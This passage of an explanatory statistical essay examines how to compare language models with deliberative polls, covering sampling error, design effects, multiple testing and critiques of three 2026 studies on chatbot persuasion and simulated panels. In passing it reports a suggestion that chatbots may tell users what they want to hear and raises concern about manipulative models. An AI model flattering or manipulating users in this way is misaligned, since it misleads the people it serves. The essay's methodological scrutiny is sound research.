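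The correlation between two halves is lower than the true ceiling, however, because both halves contain sampling error and a perfect prediction would contain none. For differences between full-time workers and unemployed people, the two halves correlated at 0.55 and the model correlated with a half-sample at 0.51, which looks almost perfect. By the attenuation formula, a perfect prediction would have reached about √0.55, or 0.74. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four common ways of estimating such ceilings for brain recordings and likewise found that existing methods can set them too low.

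With a deliberative poll, a researcher should split the panel into halves by discussion room rather than by person. If members of the same room end up in both halves, the room's influence makes the halves look more alike and the panel seem more reliable than it is. Splitting by room still doesn't remove influences that everyone shared, such as the briefing materials.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is risky when the reliabilities are uncertain. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example in which the observed correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, so the corrected value is 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The usual interval, cut off at 1, runs from 0.95 to 1. The lower end drops to 0.84 after allowing for uncertainty in the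 reliabilities, each estimated from 100 people. A careful report would give both the observed and corrected correlations.

### Why many questions may count as few

A correlation across 65 questions is based on fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence, because answers to questions on the same topic tend to change together. Someone persuaded that chatbots should be predictable, for example, will probably change several answers at once. The 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues use cover only 12 topics, and more than half come from the Meta forum.

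Suppose the panel's shifts on any two questions about the same topic have a correlation of 0.7, and so do the model's. The two questions' contributions to the correlation between panel and model then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. With an average of 5.4 questions per topic, the design effect is 1 + 4.4 × 0.49, or about 3.2, so the 65 questions give about as much information as 20 independent ones. The correlation between panel and model needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 0.24 to 0.44.

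Miller found effects of this size in ordinary tests of language models. In one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. In another, it raised the standard error by only 10%, so a researcher has to calculate the effect for each test. One way is to resample whole topics instead of single questions, although with only 12 topics the result will be rough.

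A panel's answers to different questions are also linked, because the same people gave them. If the lottery happened to pick too many chatbot enthusiasts, the panel's verdicts on many proposals would be too favourable, and asking the same people more questions would not correct that.

Asking more questions does not correct a panel's bias either. If self-selection raises support by 10 points on every proposal, the support of a model that matches the population exactly will look 10 points too low on average, whether there are 10 questions or 1,000.

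A panel's bias affects its correlation with a model only if the bias varies between questions. Suppose true support has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, and the panel's bias has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to true support. A model that predicted the population's opinions perfectly would have a correlation of 15/√(15² + 5²), or 0.95, with the panel, even if the panel were very large. A model with the same bias as the panel would have a correlation of 1.00 and would appear more accurate.

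### Variation in the model's answers

Most models give different answers when asked the same question again, but the examples so far treat a model's position as a known number. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, warns that the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between rival models.

This can make a close comparison inconclusive. If models A and B had each answered only 100 times, the midpoint between their positions would have a standard error of 3.4 points, larger than the 393-member panel's 2.5 points. The researcher could no longer say that A was closer, even with the simple interval. With 10,000 answers each, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points. Collecting repeated answers costs little compared with recruiting people, so researchers have little reason to leave this error large.

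However, repeating a question reduces only the random variation in the model's answers to it. In Miller's example, where scores are right or wrong and questions vary evenly in difficulty, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

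Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to avoid variation between runs, because this can change the result. A model that supports a proposal in 60% of runs at its normal temperature may support it in every run at zero temperature.

A model's answers can also vary with the wording of a question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tests four models under two prompt formats, one asking for a single answer and the other for a distribution of answers, with two runs of each. All runs of one wording share its effect, so twenty runs of each of five wordings provide less information than 100 independent answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a finding that standard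 errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

### Testing many models and questions

A benchmark usually involves many tests. If there are no real differences, 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. Six models can be paired in 15 ways, and a developer who chooses which comparison to report can nearly always find a flattering one.

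The simplest remedy is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. Hewitt and colleagues found one significant difference between models among 12 topics, with a p-value of 0.01, but it was not significant after adjustment; multiplying by 12 gives 0.12. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses, is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

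No adjustment can correct the problem if the researcher chooses the questions or the margin after seeing the results. Bafna and colleagues published their predictions, tests and thresholds before the survey began. A researcher comparing a model with an old deliberative poll cannot publish a plan before the panel's verdict exists, but can still register one before questioning the model.

### How many respondents a model is worth

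Correlations and margins are hard to compare across studies. For models that simulate survey answers, Huang, Wu and Wang (2026) propose a more intuitive measure in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, which is the number of human respondents the model is worth. They imagine the model as a call centre that holds a fixed number of real people, drawn at random from the population, and sends each query to one of them. If the centre holds only 20 people, asking 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of what those 20 think, but no more information about the population than a survey of 20.

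To estimate this number, the researchers need a set of questions that real people have already answered. The model answers each question many times, playing people with various backgrounds. For each k, the researchers calculate an interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. When k is small, the interval is wide and usually contains it. As k grows, the interval shrinks around the model's own average and starts to miss the human average. In their illustration, true support is 40% and the model's simulated support is 60%. Intervals from up to six answers are too wide to be useful, and those from 18 or more are too narrow to include the true figure.

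The method picks the largest k at which the intervals miss the human average on no more than a set share of questions. For 95% intervals, the limit is 2.5% rather than 5%, because the human average is an estimate and up to about half of the true misses may go undetected. The method also widens the intervals by a factor C, since an ordinary interval around a biased average can never reach 95% coverage. Dividing k by C gives the number of people the model is equivalent to.

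Huang and colleagues tested eight models, the newest of which was GPT-5 mini. On 385 opinion questions from American surveys, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were about as informative as a random sample of 58 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, all eight were only as informative as a sample of about 20 pupils or fewer. Newer models may do better, but generating more answers from the same model does not help, because it leaves the model's bias unchanged.

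The figure of 58 does not show that GPT-4o could replace a mini-public, even though it is larger than the median mini-public's 40 members. It is based on ordinary survey opinions, not opinions after discussion. It also describes performance on most questions, so the model could be much further off on the remaining few.

The measure would be difficult to use with deliberative polls. The opinion questions had at least 400 human answers each, but if the human averages came from panels of 40, the panels' chance errors would make the model look worse. With C set to 2, as in the experiments, and ordinary intervals for shares, even a perfect model would seem to be worth only about 11 people.

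The method also needs many independent questions. Its coverage can fall short of the target by up to √(2/m), where m is the number of questions. With 65 independent questions, a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only about 77% coverage, although its actual coverage may be higher.

### How large a panel each claim needs

The same formulas can show in advance whether a planned panel is large enough. The sizes below assume an unbiased panel, opinion close to evenly split, and a model whose position is known exactly. At these sizes, each of the first three claims, if true, has an 80% chance of passing its test at the 5% level. For equivalence, "true" means that the model's position exactly matches the population's; for the claim that one of two models is closer, it means that the nearer model's does.

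For the correlation, the table gives the panel size at which sampling error lowers the result by no more than a tenth, calculated with the same spread of shifts as before. With such a panel, it takes about 37 independent questions to detect a true correlation of 0.5 and about 106 to detect one of 0.3.

The larger sizes include the design effect of 2.175 assumed for weighting and discussion. Under that assumption, the Meta forum's 393 US participants are too few to test any of the claims listed, though only slightly so for the coarsest. All sizes are rounded to the nearest ten.

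| Claim | Simple random sample | With design effect of 2.175 |
|---|---|---|
| Model sides with the majority, true support 60% | 200 | 430 |
| Model sides with the majority, true support 55% | 780 | 1,710 |
| Model matches the panel within 10 points | 210 | 470 |
| Model matches the panel within 5 points | 860 | 1,860 |
| One model is closer, models 20 points apart | 200 | 430 |
| One model is closer, models 6 points apart | 2,180 | 4,740 |
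| Model and panel move together, correlation lowered by at most a tenth | 430 | 930 |

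## How three studies of 2026 compared models with deliberative polls

Three studies published in 2026 compared language models with deliberative polls of between 393 and 962 people. Panels of that size could support few of the claims in the last table. But a panel too small to separate two similar models can still reveal a model that is far from the panel's views, so what each study can show depends on the size of the gap it found.

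### Conversations with a chatbot

To measure models' influence on their users, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated the proposals in one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models released in 2025, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest formed a control group and talked about travel.

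The reference was the average change in ratings among participants in four polls. The 2023 Meta forum supplied 36 of the 65 proposals. The other 29 came from three America in One Room events, on climate and energy (962 participants), democratic reform (582), and a range of national issues (523). From the national issues event, the researchers took the proposals on taxes and benefits. They left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the latest poll.

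Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support among the chatbot users too. The association was significant for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the Meta forum's (p = 0.01). It was not significant in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that the result did not come simply from answering the questions twice or from talking to a chatbot, whatever the topic. But the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 256 in the main group, so a real association would have been harder to detect there. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing.

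Hewitt and colleagues describe no adjustment for the polls' sampling error in the paper or its supplement. This does little harm to the main result, since sampling error tends to weaken a real association rather than create one. With the spread of shifts assumed earlier, even a perfect match on the Meta forum's proposals would produce a correlation of only about 0.76.

A bigger worry is that each set of proposals covers only six topics. The researchers say that their test of polarization allowed for links between proposals on the same topic, but they don't say whether the main test did. If it did, the published p-values stand. If it treated every proposal as independent, its p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.43 and 0.42. Under the earlier assumptions about related questions, each set carries only as much information as about ten independent proposals, so a correlation would have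 to reach 0.63 to be significant. The evidence would be borderline even for the two sets together, where the threshold is 0.44.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post about the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge a further assumption, that another random sample of the public would not have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. They also say that a correlation of zero or below is cause for concern, but that a correlation of one is not the goal.

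Even this modest use of the polls could produce a false alarm by chance. With about 20 independent proposals, a model whose measured correlation should average 0.4 could score anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.72. A developer who saw a score of zero would need to repeat the test on more topics before concluding that the model's influence had gone wrong.

### Differences between the six models

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the models' effects and describe the results as strikingly similar. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 2, two models' effects on a single proposal would have to differ by about 0.85 points to be significant. Most of the shifts among US members of the Meta forum were smaller. Combining the proposals in a topic makes the test more sensitive,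 by an amount that depends on how closely the proposals are related.

The experiment therefore gives no basis for ranking the models or, without an equivalence test, for concluding that their influence is the same. A larger deliberative poll would not reduce the noise, which depends on the number of chatbot users.

Chatbots and polls differed most clearly on polarization. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points (p = 0.02), while in the chatbot conversations it grew by 0.03 (p = 0.71). These p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.13 and 0.08, so the difference of 0.34 has a margin of error of about 0.31. The difference is only just significant, and it would no longer be significant if the polls' standard error were 15% larger. The design effect of 1.45 assumed earlier for group discussion would make that standard error 20% larger.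 The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

The spread of individual opinions shows the same pattern. Its standard deviation fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 in the chatbot conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas members of a discussion group disagree with each other.

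### Simulated members of America in One Room

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Ahmed Wali and Hassaan Tayyab ask whether a model can imitate how panel members change their minds. They turned each of the 526 participants in the 2019 Dallas poll into a persona, a short description with 13 characteristics such as party, age, income and state. A model answered survey questions as each persona, then answered them again after reading a balanced briefing, without seeing its earlier answers.

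GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions for all 526, and three other models each answered 20 questions for 100 personas. The study focuses on five questions about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. The human participants had become slightly less hostile on average. In the table, a positive shift is meant to indicate more hostility, and the last column gives the design effect at which the difference from the human participants would stop being significant.

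| Group | Average shift | 95% interval | Design effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.43 to −1.29 | 148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | −1.19 to −0.89 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | −1.56 to −1.29 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 1.6 |

The statistical model behind these comparisons has random effects for person and question. These account for similarities among one person's answers and for cases where everyone tends to shift in the same direction on a question. The model has no term for the participants' discussion groups, so the human interval is probably too narrow.

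This makes no difference for four of the models, even in the most pessimistic case considered earlier, where heavy weighting and strong influence within groups gave a design effect of 4.2. But DeepSeek V3's gap would disappear with a design effect of 1.6. The published result for DeepSeek is also unclear, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.051 while the reported estimate and standard error imply about 0.014.

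DeepSeek still changed its individual answers much less than the participants did. On these questions, 97% of its answers moved by less than one point, compared with 24.5% of the human answers. Its average change was close to theirs because the participants' changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

### A coding choice that matters more than sampling error

Agreeing with four of the five statements is a sign of hostility, but agreeing that the other side has good reasons is a sign of respect. Wali and Tayyab note this in their appendix, yet their published averages can be reproduced only by adding up all five shifts without reversing that item.

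| Statement about "those people" | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Average as published | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
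| Average with "good reasons" reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

Reversing the item triples the human shift, to a value far outside the published interval. Gemini was claimed to have moved more than six times as far as people, but with the item reversed it moved about twice as far. Even this average is misleading, because Gemini overshot on three of the statements and moved slightly the wrong way on the other two. The paper does not give the separate shifts for Claude and Llama, but if reversing the item changed their averages as little as it changed Gemini's, they too would have moved only about twice as far as people.

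GPT-5.1 moved in a more hostile direction than the participants on all five statements, so its failure does not depend on how the statements are combined.

The wording of the prompts also had large effects. When the researchers named the opposing party in the questions instead of saying "those people", and left out independents, Gemini's shift shrank from −1.36 to −0.34, close to the published human figure, and GPT-5.1's shrank from 0.50 to 0.24. When they replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, both models became 0.75 points less hostile. Such articles should not change anyone's view of the other party, so part of the apparent response to information must come from adding text to the prompt.

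The participants in Dallas also had four days of moderated discussion and sessions with competing experts, while the personas only read. Wali and Tayyab tried adding comments from other simulated participants, which lowered GPT-5.1's shift to 0.17 but made Gemini overshoot even more. But GPT-5.1 became more hostile on average towards the other party in every version with a political briefing, which is the most reliable finding about the five models.

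The same study's finding of a small gap between GPT-5.1 and people is much less secure. On 47 policy questions, GPT-5.1's average shift differed from the human average by 0.036 points (p = 0.005), but with a design effect of 2.175 the difference would no longer be significant. A gap this small would hardly matter in practice, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 imitated people well, because the average combines policies that gained support with policies that lost it. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 questions.

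### The Korean panel on nuclear reactors

In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, on which construction had stopped in July. Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the panel favoured resuming construction by a larger margin than many had expected. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, records that the event used Fishkin's deliberative polling model.

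Its recruitment figures come from the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 Public Deliberation Committee's own survey report (2017):

| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 20,006 | |
| Willing to take part | 5,981 | 29.9% |
| Chosen by stratified lottery | 500 | 8.4% |
| Attended the orientation | 478 | 95.6% |
| In the final panel | 471 | 98.5% |

Attendance was far higher than at the US Meta forum, where 40.6% of those invited completed the process. Of the 500 people chosen, 29 are missing from the result. Their absence could not have changed the majority, because support for resuming construction would have been between 56.0%, if all 29 had wanted to halt it, and 61.8%, if all had wanted to resume it.

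The lottery gave seats in proportion to sex, age and opinion on the reactors, as measured in the first survey, so only questions without a quota can provide evidence of self-selection. When the first survey asked about nuclear power in general, 16.8% of all respondents did not know which policy they preferred, compared with 7.5% of the people who later formed the panel. Among those with a preference, similar shares wanted less nuclear power (about 49% of the panel and 47% of all respondents).

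The quota for opinion also made the result more precise. The committee gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for the final 59.5%, compared with 4.4 under the formula for a simple random sample. Fixing the size of each opinion group removes more than a third of the variance because members' first answers predicted their last ones well. At the end, 94% of those who had initially wanted to resume construction supported resuming it, as did 55% of the undecided and 19% of those who had wanted to halt it.

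The earlier design effect of 1.45 for group discussion raises this margin of error from 3.6 points to 4.3. The majority for resuming would remain statistically significant unless the design effect reached about 7.

### The simulated panel

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent was a language model given one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

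The next table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who took a side. The real panel's figures come from its first survey, one taken after members had studied the materials, and a last one after three days of discussion.

| Panel or model | First survey | After information | After discussion | Final gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
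| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.1) |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | −14.2 (−21.5 to −7.3) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | −10.1 (−15.4 to −4.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | −28.6 (−35.6 to −21.9) |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | −22.3 (−30.2 to −13.9) |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | −16.2 (−22.2 to −10.1) |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the simulated groups and redrawing a panel of 471 people. The intervals therefore include chance in the draw of the real panel, but they leave out the effect of its discussion groups and the quota for opinion, which made the real panel more precise. These two omissions almost cancel out under the earlier assumption about discussion, since the simple margin of 4.4 points is close to the 4.3 calculated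 above.

Even the smallest gap, GPT-4.1-mini's 10.1 points, would remain significant unless the panel's variance was nearly five times what the researchers assumed. GPT-4.1-mini's majority for halting is less certain than this gap, because 49.1% is so close to half that another run of the simulation could have produced a figure above half.

The earlier midpoint rule helps rank these models. All six ended well below the panel, so of any two, the one with the higher share in favour of resuming is closer to it, and a few points of error in the panel's share would not change the ranking. GPT-4.1-mini is clearly closer than DeepSeek-V4.1. It also appears closer than GPT-6-luna, but the 4.1-point gap between them is within the simulation's random variation.

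In another version, Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. Five of the six models then finished within 8 points of the panel. The intervals for GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini narrowly included zero, while those for GPT-6-sol, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and Qwen-3.8-flash narrowly excluded it. A slightly wider human interval would have changed which models appeared to match the panel. The improvement came mostly from agents repeating the side they had been given.

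### What the panel's steady average conceals

The real panel's support for resuming barely changed, from 57.0% to 59.2%, but many members changed their opinions. In the first survey, 35.8% were undecided. By the end, when members had to choose a side, 19.7% of the panel had moved from undecided to resuming and 16.1% from undecided to halting. Only 7.5% had switched sides.

The committee's results by age show large movements in opposite directions. The first column below leaves out the undecided.

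| Age | For resuming, first survey | For resuming, final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 38% | 57% |
| 30s | 32% | 52% |
| 40s | 41% | 45% |
| 50s | 69% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 85% | 78% |

The age groups averaged 94 members, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, but those among people in their 20s and 30s are about 20 points. A simulation in which nobody changed sides would have missed all of these changes and still come within about 2 points of the panel's final average. Matching the average would therefore have been only weak evidence that the agents deliberated like people, but they missed it by 10 to 29 points, which is much stronger evidence that they did not.

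A closer test would follow individuals from one survey to the next, but the committee released individual records only for the first. Researchers can't check which members the arguments persuaded or compare the 29 missing people's answers with everyone else's. They have only the total number of switches between the first and last surveys. As a rough comparison, 14% to 35% of the agents changed their answers between reading the summaries and the end of the debate.

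The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one, which had expert presentations, questions and moderators. Jang and colleagues therefore tested whether a short debate between agents could reproduce the effect of a three-day event. Their results do not show whether a fuller simulation would fail in the same way.

The researchers did rule out one other explanation, that information about the real panel's recommendation to resume construction had influenced the models' answers. All six models had this information, but when the researchers repeated the simulation with a fictional name for the plant, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result.

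### Findings that do not need a human reference

Some of the most informative comparisons in these studies are between two versions of the same simulation. Uncertainty about the panel can't affect them.

Jang and colleagues ran two tests whose results do not depend on the Korean panel. In the first, they repeated their debates with agents who could not see one another's contributions. The final shares differed from those in the ordinary debates by at most 9 points, so a large part of the movement did not depend on discussion. In the second, they gave agents the same argument with different labels. Between 81% and 93% changed sides when the label presented the argument as their own previous statement, but only 10% to 57% did when the label attributed it to another participant.

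Wali and Tayyab's comparison of questions about the two parties works the same way. After the briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) but much less critical of their own (−1.09). The human interval does not affect that difference.

Another 2026 study, *Can LLMs deliberate?*, compares models with human deliberation on the content of the discussion instead of the verdict. It covers 1,980 simulated five-agent discussions, using 11 model configurations and 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 for quality and the human ones 2.98, which was not a significant difference.

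The gap in the range of perspectives was much larger, at 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for people. People's views also became more alike during discussion, while the agents' views spread out. Hewitt and colleagues saw a similar contrast between polls and chatbot conversations, although their chatbot users were real people.

Prompting for good deliberation slightly improved shared understanding (p = 0.005), but the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for topics.

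### Bias and the use of simulated people

Self-selection in the polls matters mainly for Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench, because the other two studies test only whether models can imitate the people who attended. Members of the polls and users of Prolific had all agreed to take part in surveys, and may respond to new information more readily than people who refuse. If this affects some proposals more than others, both groups will shift in similar ways, and the correlation will overstate how closely the chatbots' influence matches informed discussion among the whole public. Worst-case bounds or a limit on how much participants differ from non-participants would show how serious this might be, but DeliberationBench includes neither.

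Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to make the benchmark much cheaper to run by testing each new model on simulated users first and recruiting real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. But this requires simulated users who change their minds as people do, and the models in the other two studies failed to do so. A simulated user who is too easily persuaded could make a harmless model look manipulative, and one who never changes their mind would let every model pass. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to check their simulation against experiments with real people. That check should use topics and models that played no part in building the simulation.
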